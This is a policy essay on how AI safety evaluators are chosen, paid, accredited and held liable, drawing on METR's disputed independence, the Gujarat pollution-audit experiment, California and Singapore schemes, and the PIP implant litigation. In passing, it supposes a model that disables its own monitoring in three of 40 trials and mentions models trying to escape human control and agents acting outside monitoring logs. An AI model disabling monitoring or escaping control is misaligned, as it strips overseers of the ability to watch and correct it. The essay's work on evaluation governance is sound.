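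Anthropic wants its evaluators to avoid both financial and operational dependence on it, but an evaluator can easily avoid one without the other. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay, but it relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this in a note on independence.

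### The dispute over METR

Gyges argues that METR fails every part of this test. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

Gyges also examines METR's funding. METR accepts free tokens, the AI companies' main product. The largest funder of nonprofit work on AI, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, according to Gyges. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the donors meant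 the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

This conflict is real but indirect. Coefficient Giving presumably funds work on AI risk because it wants someone to find the dangers, so its funders' aims may be at odds with their financial interests.

METR's political critics object instead to the ties and views of the people who work there. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that opponents have singled out people at METR and other evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about an AI catastrophe. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, attacks METR's chief executive for having supported open borders. It portrays evaluators as partisans who use safety to gain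 control over the AI industry.

Someone's views on immigration don't show whether their tests are sound, but the complaint is right that people who joined the field because they fear AI may read ambiguous evidence as alarming. A friend of the developer might call the three failures in 40 a quirk, while someone who has spent ten years expecting AI to turn on its makers might call them proof. Gyges expects METR to be too soft and the political critics expect it to be too harsh, and both could be right about different members of the team.

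*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic at the campaign group ControlAI, also disputes evaluators' independence and argues that evaluations take the burden of proof off AI companies. In the example, the release goes ahead unless the evaluator can show the danger is real. If the developer had to show the model was safe, three unexplained failures would be enough to stop the release.

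METR responds mainly through disclosure, publishing a conflict-of-interest policy and a list of its funders. It also says it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though the rule as stated doesn't cover investors in those companies. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

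Readers who know about a conflict of interest can discount a finding, but they can't tell how much to discount it. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would cost METR fairly little and be more convincing than METR's own account of them.

METR can also point to its record. It publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports in its May and November reviews, which an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic wouldn't have done. But METR accepted both times that the risk was low, so neither review put it in the position of the evaluator with the Monday release.

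Using several evaluators is a better answer, as long as they don't have the same weaknesses. Anthropic already works with several and is in early discussions with Hugging Face about adding another. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of playing down a serious finding. If they decide independently, all three will play it down less than 1% of the time. If they all do it for the same reason, such as fear of losing access, the figure stays close to 20%.

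*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds the same people and funders across many AI evaluation organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. A developer that wants an independent second opinion should therefore look for an evaluator whose funders and history differ from the first one's, even if it is slightly less expert.

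According to Curi, developers and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit. That is a good argument about the few people who can interpret a frontier training run, but a weaker one about work such as checking whether a company's monitoring covers every copy of a model, which an experienced security engineer from outside the field could probably learn to do. Evaluators can also keep someone with a conflict of interest off a particular job and still use that person's expertise on other jobs.

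### What happened in Gujarat

These arguments are mostly about what sort of people evaluators are. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that who chooses and pays them may matter more.

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile factory. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

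Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different auditing system on 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). A random half used the new system for two years, while the others kept hiring their own auditors.

The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the first group and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings during unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges couldn't audit these plants, so they had no business to win or lose. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

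The researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system. For smoke and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit and had put 73% of them just below it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the client hadn't chosen them, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

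The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit is 30. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and without the most extreme readings it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's focus on extreme pollution probably explains this. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

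### What carries over to AI

An evaluator's good character doesn't show that the way it is chosen and paid is sound. The Gujarati audit firms responded to how they were chosen and paid, and were neither honest nor dishonest by nature. Nothing suggests that AI evaluators invent results as these auditors did, but even a scrupulous evaluator can choose the milder wording when two wordings are defensible.

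Rotating auditors and threatening to revoke their licences weren't enough either, because a lenient auditor could still expect more business than a strict one. Lawmakers who let developers choose their evaluators shouldn't expect such rules alone to do much to prevent leniency.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors can take a higher fee and go on guessing if nobody checks their work, and even checked auditors gain from a reputation for leniency unless they are assigned to clients. A scheme that copied only the central pool might therefore disappoint.

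The bonuses would be the hardest part to copy. An engineering college can find out who was right by measuring the same chimney again, but AI safety has nothing equivalent to measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing", and that companies and evaluators should publish the evidence so that others can judge it. If evaluators earned a bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator, both would learn to run the same conventional tests. A scheme could instead pay a bonus for finding weaknesses deliberately planted in a model.

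Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, and each could complete an audit in three one-day visits. AI has far fewer capable evaluators, and they need weeks to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has a lot to learn about each client. For AI, assignments of two or three years might be reasonable.

Honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator could shut a plant down. If nobody can delay an AI release, the developer may go ahead despite an evaluator's honest report.

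### What the evaluators ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on 18 September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent. They keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes any payment depend on what they find.
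2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the developer's board directly, and developers can redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
4. Developers don't retaliate over unflattering findings, for example by suing, and evaluators have funding that will continue after such findings.
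5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid private conversations with relevant staff.

Some current arrangements fall short of the conditions. Anthropic's joint investment with Accenture looks like significant business, even though it concerns evaluation. OpenAI's rule that Apollo Research may speak freely only with approved employees is hard to reconcile with the fifth condition.

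The fourth condition would help most in the example, because the evaluator could report the finding without worrying about how to pay its staff in the spring. But the Forum doesn't say where the money should come from, and its conditions still let developers choose their evaluators. It also doesn't rule out free tokens or flat fees. A flat fee removes the immediate reward for a favourable result, but the evaluator may still hope for another contract. Several signatories run organisations that could get work if developers accept the letter, so they had little reason to ask for someone else to choose the evaluator.

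### Who would pay for the bad news?

| Funding model | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator could lose by reporting the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | Developer | Developer | The next contract |
| No fee, free tokens | Developer | Donors, with model use from the developer | Access and tokens |
| Philanthropy, without the developer's help | The evaluator itself | Donors | A donor's support |
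| Levy with neutral assignment | A clearinghouse | Developers, through a common fund | Little, unless the developer can leave |
| Government evaluator | Government | Taxpayers | Political support |
| Insurer | Insurer | Developer, through its premiums | The insurer's business |

Apollo Research defends charging developers for evaluations. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market fee and refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. It accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that evaluation. Fees let an evaluator hire people and grow without waiting for a donor. But in the week before a release, the evaluator's staff know the developer might hire them again next year, which puts pressure on them to please it. A three-year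 contract that the developer can't cancel early would remove much of that pressure.

An evaluator on METR's terms has the advantage of having no fee to lose, but it could still lose its access. That loss may matter more than a fee to a small nonprofit whose reputation depends on seeing what others can't. Donors could pay for the tokens, as Gyges's criticism implies somebody should, but they can't buy access to an unreleased model that the developer refuses to share.

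Philanthropists can also pay for tests that need no cooperation from the developer. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, so nobody at those companies could soften the results. However, such an evaluator has to wait for the release, so it would find the three failures only after the public had the model.

The closest proposal to the Gujarat system is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Developers would pay a fee into a system that funds accredited auditors, and a federal clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. A developer couldn't punish an evaluator for reporting failures by giving the next audit to someone else, because the clearinghouse would assign it.

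The fee is opt-in, though, which is a serious weakness. A developer that loses $300 million because of one auditor could opt out. A compulsory levy would prevent this and needn't cost much. A levy of 0.05% of revenue on six developers with average annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $60 million a year, enough for several organisations the size of METR.

A clearinghouse could also come under political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and therefore wants private auditors to do the testing under government oversight. But officials who can't change a report might still assign harsh auditors to difficult developers and lenient auditors to friendly ones. A public lottery among the evaluators qualified for a particular danger would leave much less room for this. If only two or three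 evaluators were qualified, developers could still guess which one they would get, but they couldn't choose their evaluator.

Government evaluators, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, don't need a developer's money, but they do need its cooperation unless a law compels it. The governments they answer to may also want a model released. In September a White House official told Curi that if AI companies are so worried, "they have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". A government evaluator who wanted to delay a popular American product might get little support from a government with that attitude.

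An insurer has its own reason to want to know about a model's dangers, because it may have to pay for the damage. It could refuse to cover the release until the developer fixes the problem. But its financial interest in preventing damage is capped at the policy limit. If it has insured the developer for $500 million and the model does $20 billion of damage, the insurer bears 2.5% of the loss. The developer could also release the model uninsured unless the law required insurance. Insurers may also belong to the evaluators' social circle, as Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

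A compulsory levy with assignment by lottery is the best of these options for the example, but it needs a law and more evaluators than now exist. Until then, developers could keep the evaluators they have chosen and let an outside body pick a second one by lot to repeat some of the tests. Developers could also agree with both evaluators, before testing starts, on which results will delay a release. If they agreed to delay release whenever a model disables its monitoring in more than one trial in 40, the evaluator on Wednesday would only have to count the three trials in which this happened.

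## Who decides which evaluators are competent, and who checks their work?

A lottery among qualified evaluators needs a list of them, and few governments keep one. Singapore announced an accreditation programme for AI testers in May 2026. Businesses were struggling to find capable testing firms without a clear definition of a qualified one, according to the country's economic development agency (EDB, 2026). California will keep a register of AI auditors from 2029, but the law doesn't require the state to test their skills before they join.

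### What would an accreditor look at?

An accreditor assessing a team that tests whether AI models could help a novice make a dangerous virus would probably start with the team's skills. The team needs a virologist, who can spot a laboratory protocol that looks right but wouldn't work, and an AI engineer, who knows how to get the best performance from a model. CVs won't show whether they can run a good test together, so the accreditor could also watch them at work, as UKAS staff do when they assess certifiers.

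The team would also have to show that its test measures what it is meant to. A model might answer 300 virology questions well and still be of little use to a novice in the lab. The team could check this by asking novices to try a harmless procedure with and without the model's help. It should also know how often its graders are wrong.

The accreditor would then check who has access to the team's questions, which might help an attacker, and to any unreleased models the team holds. The accreditor needn't require everyone to have a security clearance. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues include clearances among their criteria for choosing who develops an evaluation, but point out that much biological testing can use harmless tasks, such as troubleshooting laboratory methods.

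To judge impartiality, the accreditor would read the team's contracts and list of funders, and ask who decides when a member has a conflict of interest. To assess quality control, it might pick an old report and ask who checked the numbers before publication. It would also ask how the team handles complaints about errors in its reports. Someone other than the report's main author should handle each complaint, and the team should publish any correction. ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, already has rules on most of this.

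Accrediting an evaluation team doesn't validate its test or certify its members. If the team's only virologist leaves, the team may stay accredited until its next review even though nobody there can judge a model's virology answers. An accreditor could address this by naming the key staff and requiring the team to report when any of them leaves.

Certifying individuals has the opposite weakness, because a skilled person can work for a firm that is afraid of losing its client. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a wide range of certificates for people who work with AI, including one accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. A general certificate is weak evidence that someone can evaluate a frontier model. A validated test is easier to share, since any competent team could use it, but a careless team can still get the wrong answer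 from a good test.

### Singapore accredits testers

The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. The programme launched in October 2026 with five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that the programme recognises each firm for specific testing skills, so an accredited firm isn't necessarily qualified to test every kind of AI system.

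AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria for accrediting firms that sell technical testing of generative AI applications, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot. The foundation compares a firm's testing service with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore, and checks that the firm can do what it advertises. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

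The foundation states clearly that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a system the firm has tested is safe. An accredited assessment doesn't cover risks that emerge later, differences in how a customer deploys the system, problems in connecting it to other companies' systems, or changes made after the test. These exclusions include many of the ways an AI agent could do serious harm, so the programme isn't yet a way to approve evaluators of frontier models.

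The published criteria don't mention information security or independence from the client, although the foundation may consider them under another heading. The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to potential customers. This is useful while the market is small, but an accreditor trying to build an industry may be reluctant to expel one of its first five members.

### UKAS accredits the certifiers of companies

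In November 2025 BSI became the first certifier accredited by UKAS to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to BSI (2025), it also has Dutch accreditation for the same work. UKAS's pilot had seven certifiers in its first group, including Desai's firm Schellman, and 12 more organisations in its second. EW News reports that ISOQAR, also in the first group, has since gained accreditation.

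UKAS describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for governing how organisations develop and use AI. The certifier examines the management system, including who is responsible for a risk and whether anyone reviews it, but doesn't have to attack the company's models. The certificate would still be correct if a developer followed its procedures perfectly, decided that a risk was acceptable, and released a model that helps criminals break into hospitals.

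Such a certificate can be useful, because a company with no process for handling incidents is unlikely to handle them well. But a customer who reads "accredited AI certification" in an advertisement could easily believe that somebody has tested the AI.

The AICPA and AIUC offering that Desai cites comes closer to checking behaviour, because it adds quarterly tests of AI agents to an accountant's examination. If a company gives an agent access to customers' bank details in February, a quarterly test should cover the change by May, while an annual one might not until the following January. Accountants have long-standing rules on independence and professional discipline, but those rules don't show whether the technical testers are good at attacking agents. Buyers should therefore ask who ran the tests and how hard they tried.

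### What California and Virginia have enacted

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The first requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

The law covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, although the Transparency Coalition describes it as a ban on any unregistered AI audit. If a developer invites METR to study whether its models deceive people, and no state law is involved, METR probably won't have to register. The register may also be little used at first. As of July 2026, California hadn't enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's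 *SB 813* (2026).

To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and the procedure it follows, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The state must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. Registration therefore isn't accreditation, but it will let buyers compare auditors' stated methods.

Registered auditors face stricter rules. They can't audit their own work or a company in which they have an interest that could impair their judgment. They must assemble a team with the necessary skills and keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years. They also can't assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version forbids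 seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could join the client as soon as it ends.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards instead. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the state's accountancy board. Different bodies could therefore judge an accounting firm and a research nonprofit for the same mistake in the same kind of audit, and the accountancy board may know little about AI.

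The second law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of auditor. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must set criteria for designating auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must describe their staff's qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. Hiring an IVO is voluntary. IVOs can charge market rates, but their pay can't depend on the result.

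An earlier version would have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and relies on working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. This should bring in more expertise, but it also gives developers a say in who may audit them.

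Virginia has only commissioned a study. VPAP's *HB797* (2026) shows that the original bill would have let a state agency license IVOs, but the final version has a legislative commission study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The governor approved the bill on 8 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and it took effect on 1 July. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs the commission to consider how large the risks are, whether they are measurable, and what a framework would cost. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider licensing. Its report was due by 1 November 2026, and the Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027.

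| Programme | Who it approves | Timing | Check on entry | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Firms that test generative AI applications | Running since October 2026 | Review of each testing service, and of the firm's finances and capacity | Renewal every 12 months |
| UKAS, for ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Running since November 2025 | Detailed assessment, with certifiers observed at work | Regular reassessment |
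| California AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with state law | Register due by January 2029 | Information from the auditor | Investigation after a complaint |
| California SB 813 | Auditors with proven expertise in AI risk | Criteria due by January 2028 | Application with evidence | Annual reports; possible suspension |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Study due by November 2026 | None | None |

The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal accreditation process with minimum standards for auditors, run alongside its proposed clearinghouse. Accreditation matters more there than in California's system, because a developer couldn't reject an auditor it thought incompetent. But if one body admitted auditors, assigned their work and disciplined them, auditors would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. Separating the accreditor from the office that runs the lottery would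 be safer.

### Checking evaluators after they get in

An evaluator can pass a demanding entry test and then get worse, perhaps because its best staff leave or it takes on too much work. Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate after it receives a report of a violation, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections. A weak audit could therefore go unnoticed, because the auditor and the developer may both be satisfied with it and have no reason to complain.

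An inspector could read evaluators' files, as the PCAOB does with financial auditors. The PCAOB has to sample, but the AI field is small enough that an inspector could read every file from an evaluator that completes eight assessments a year.

Complete and accurate records can still describe a poor test, so the inspector should also repeat some of the work. Suppose an evaluator got past a model's safeguards in 2 of 200 attempts, while the inspector's team, using the same budget, succeeded in 12 of 200. If both teams were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The inspector should check whether both teams tested the same version of the model before blaming the evaluator.

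Buyers also need to know about problems with evaluators. The Singapore Accreditation Council accredits the country's laboratories and certifiers, and its *CAB Status Update* (2026) publicly lists those newly accredited, suspended or withdrawn. AB 1405 requires California's agency to keep misconduct reports and share them with other agencies where necessary, but doesn't require it to publish them. A developer choosing an auditor might therefore see a normal entry for a firm with a dozen complaints against it. The agency could publish the complaints it upholds, but publishing every complaint would be unfair, since some will come from developers who disliked a result.

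SB 813 requires the agency to consider several reasons for suspending an IVO, including conflicts of interest, misleading statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. AB 1405 requires written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision before the agency removes an auditor from the register. These protections are reasonable, but people may already rely on reports the evaluator has published. A regulator that suspends an evaluator should identify which reports the problem affects, so that developers can have those evaluations repeated first.

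Suspending an evaluator is also disruptive when only three or four can do the work. An accreditor can limit the disruption by suspending only part of the accreditation. For example, an evaluator whose virologist has left could lose its approval for biology but continue to test for hacking risks.

### Is accreditation premature?

Critics of accreditation reasonably argue that nobody can certify that evaluators use the right methods before there is some agreement on what those methods are. In August 2026, Davis and colleagues published a review of 58 documents on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. Fewer than 5% of the documents, so at most two, cited an established standard or certification. The documents described more than 28 approaches to measuring 33 qualities, and over half didn't clearly specify who the auditor should be.

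The review is weaker evidence about the market. Its searches date from November 2024, before UKAS had accredited anyone for ISO/IEC 42001, and it left out the published standards of the main international standards bodies. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method rather than using an existing one, but researchers are expected to propose new methods. Still, an accreditor would struggle to find a settled method in this literature for auditing a whole AI system.

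Once an accreditor picks an evaluation method, it may be hard to drop, even after every model can pass. For example, firms that have trained their staff on a particular hacking test would have a reason to lobby to keep it.

Accreditation can also exclude the people who know most. Singapore's requirements for a track record and sound finances are easier for PwC to meet than for six scientists who started work in June. Fees could be another obstacle in California. *AB 1405* (2025), by the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, reported an estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5–10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. The final version may cost less, and the state could charge small organisations less or pay part of the cost.

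Narrow scopes address part of the objection. An accreditor can approve a team to test models' knowledge of virology without implying that it can judge a developer's whole safety programme. The scope should name the skill but leave the choice of test open, so that the team can replace a test that has become too easy. Buyers do misread scopes, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that CREST, which accredits firms that test computer security, added an optional module for "AI-Enabled Penetration Testing" in July 2026. The module covers firms that use AI in their work, but a hurried buyer might hire one to test an AI model.

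Provisional status would help new groups. The six scientists could work for a year under an established evaluator's supervision, with an inspector reading every report, before applying for full accreditation. Many small groups might also prefer to supply one expert to a larger firm's team, which California's law allows because its skill requirements apply to the team as a whole. But the larger firm then controls what the expert can publish.

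Expiry dates are the weakest of the three replies. Singapore's firms have to reapply after 12 months, which lets the foundation update its standards. But if the foundation asks the same questions each year, it will keep approving a bad test. At each renewal, the accreditor should have to show that the tests it accepts still distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones.

Standards work may produce better methods. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking generative AI and testing it with simulated attacks. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says that the standard should make results easier to reproduce and compare. Accreditors can judge evaluators by what they find without waiting for the standard. In a proficiency test, for example, an accreditor could hide 20 weaknesses in a model and require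 evaluators to find at least 14. If finding one weakness doesn't change the chance of finding another, an evaluator with an 80% chance of finding each one would pass about 91% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would pass about 6% of the time.

Waiting to accredit auditors can also delay mandatory audits. Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, calling the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have certified expertise, clear standards and consequences for misconduct. The Assembly committee concluded that the lack of rules on who may audit was the main obstacle to requiring audits. If legislators won't require audits until there are accredited auditors, and accreditors wait for methods that only develop through audits, there will be neither mandatory audits nor accredited auditors.

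The White House accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and Illinois requires audits from 2028, a year before California's register has to open. Accreditors should therefore start now with security, conflicts of interest, record-keeping and a few narrow testing skills, where they already know good practice. They should wait before accrediting anyone to judge whether a frontier model is safe overall.

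## Who should be liable when an evaluation is wrong?

An accreditor can suspend a careless evaluator, but that doesn't compensate anyone the mistake has hurt. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards against cyberattacks are sound. Three months later, criminals find an easy way past them and use the model to shut down a hospital's computers for a week. The developer loses customers. An investor who bought the developer's shares because of the report loses money, and a patient whose operation the hospital postponed becomes seriously ill.

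A lawyer would separate four questions. Did the evaluator break its contract with the developer? Did it owe a duty to the investor and the patient, who never hired it? Does the developer owe them anything for releasing the model? If so, should the favourable report protect the developer? There is little law on AI evaluators, so courts would probably start with cases about accountants and product certifiers.

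### What an evaluator owes to its client and to strangers

The contract mostly settles what the evaluator owes the developer. If the evaluator promised 200 attacks and ran 20, the developer can sue, usually up to a limit set in the contract. The developer could also sue over a false alarm that delays a release, which might cost it $300 million. If outsiders can't sue over missed dangers, the evaluator has a legal reason to resolve doubts in the developer's favor. A contract could remove that reason by ruling out claims over honest warnings.

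Courts have long hesitated to let outsiders sue auditors. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931, accountants had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer and supplied 32 copies, knowing that the company would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares, a lender that had relied on the certified figures, lost its money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that the accountants weren't liable to the lender for negligence, because one slip could then expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". They could still be liable for fraud, which included certifying accounts without genuinely believing them. Many American states now also let an outsider sue for negligence if it belonged to a limited group that the auditor knew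 would rely on the report.

Britain's highest court reached a similar result in *Caparo v. Dickman* in 1990. Caparo had taken over an electronics company and complained that the audited accounts showed a £1.3 million profit when the company had really made a loss. The judges asked whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the relationship was close enough, and whether it was fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty. They decided that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because the law requires audits so that shareholders can supervise directors, and Caparo had used the audit to choose an investment. An AI evaluator's liability could therefore depend on the audience it names. The investor in the example would have a weak claim if the evaluator wrote its report for the developer's board.

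Courts are more willing to help people who suffer physical injury. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger hurt when it crashed. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. The patient therefore has a better chance of winning than the investor, but would still have to show that the evaluator was careless and that the developer would have acted on a better report.

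### The certifier in the PIP case

Thousands of women have sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that certified PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap silicone. TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in 1997. In 2004 it also certified the implants' design, which specified a medical gel called Nusil, although PIP had begun using its own gel in late 2002. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that TÜV made 13 inspections between 1997 and 2010 without finding a breach of the rules. PIP sold nearly a million defective implants, and an estimated 400,000 women were victims, mostly in Latin America.

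PIP went into liquidation within weeks of the discovery. Its insurance covered at most €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. The women therefore looked for someone else who could pay.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sought €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the rules required. The court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) found that a notified body, such as TÜV, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The judgment also found that a notified body's role was to protect patients,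 but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, German courts had rejected every earlier PIP claim against TÜV. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

French courts took longer to agree. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, in a case joined by distributors and several hundred patients, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court ordered a retrial in 2018 because TÜV had "an obligation of vigilance" (Medical Xpress, 2018). Another group of women had meanwhile won in Toulon, and this time the Aix court agreed. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) accepted claims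 from 13,456 women and upheld a provisional €3,000 for each, or about €40 million. It rejected 6,205 other claims because the documents didn't show that the women had the model TÜV had certified.

The crucial evidence was that PIP's purchasing records showed no Nusil gel bought in 2004, though PIP made about 20,000 implants that year that were supposed to contain it. PIP had deleted the records of its unauthorised gel purchases but hadn't falsified the Nusil figures, and TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department. TÜV argued that comparing purchases with production was complicated and made sense only if there were already signs of trouble. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest court, accepted the Aix judges' reply that the mismatch was itself an obvious sign. The mismatch called for a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud because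 PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation also found fault with the auditors' conduct. Auditors from TÜV's French sister company had played down the problems they found and recommended keeping the certification, while their relationship with PIP grew steadily closer. The court held that women outside the EU could claim compensation, and that women could claim for anxiety. These rulings made TÜV's liability final but sent the cases to Lyon to settle other questions, including which years that liability covered. TÜV's lawyer complained that everyone was pursuing the company that checked PIP's procedures when PIP had committed the fraud.

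That complaint is understandable, but the French rule is fair to certifiers. It requires them only to follow up a warning in records they have already checked, not to detect every fraud. The rule would also suit AI, because a court could apply it before experts agree on how to test a model for deception. Suppose a developer tells an evaluator that it monitors everything its AI agents do. The evaluator sees that the agents took 20 million actions last month and that the monitoring system logged 2 million. Even without better evaluation methods, the evaluator can tell that it should ask about the other 18 million.

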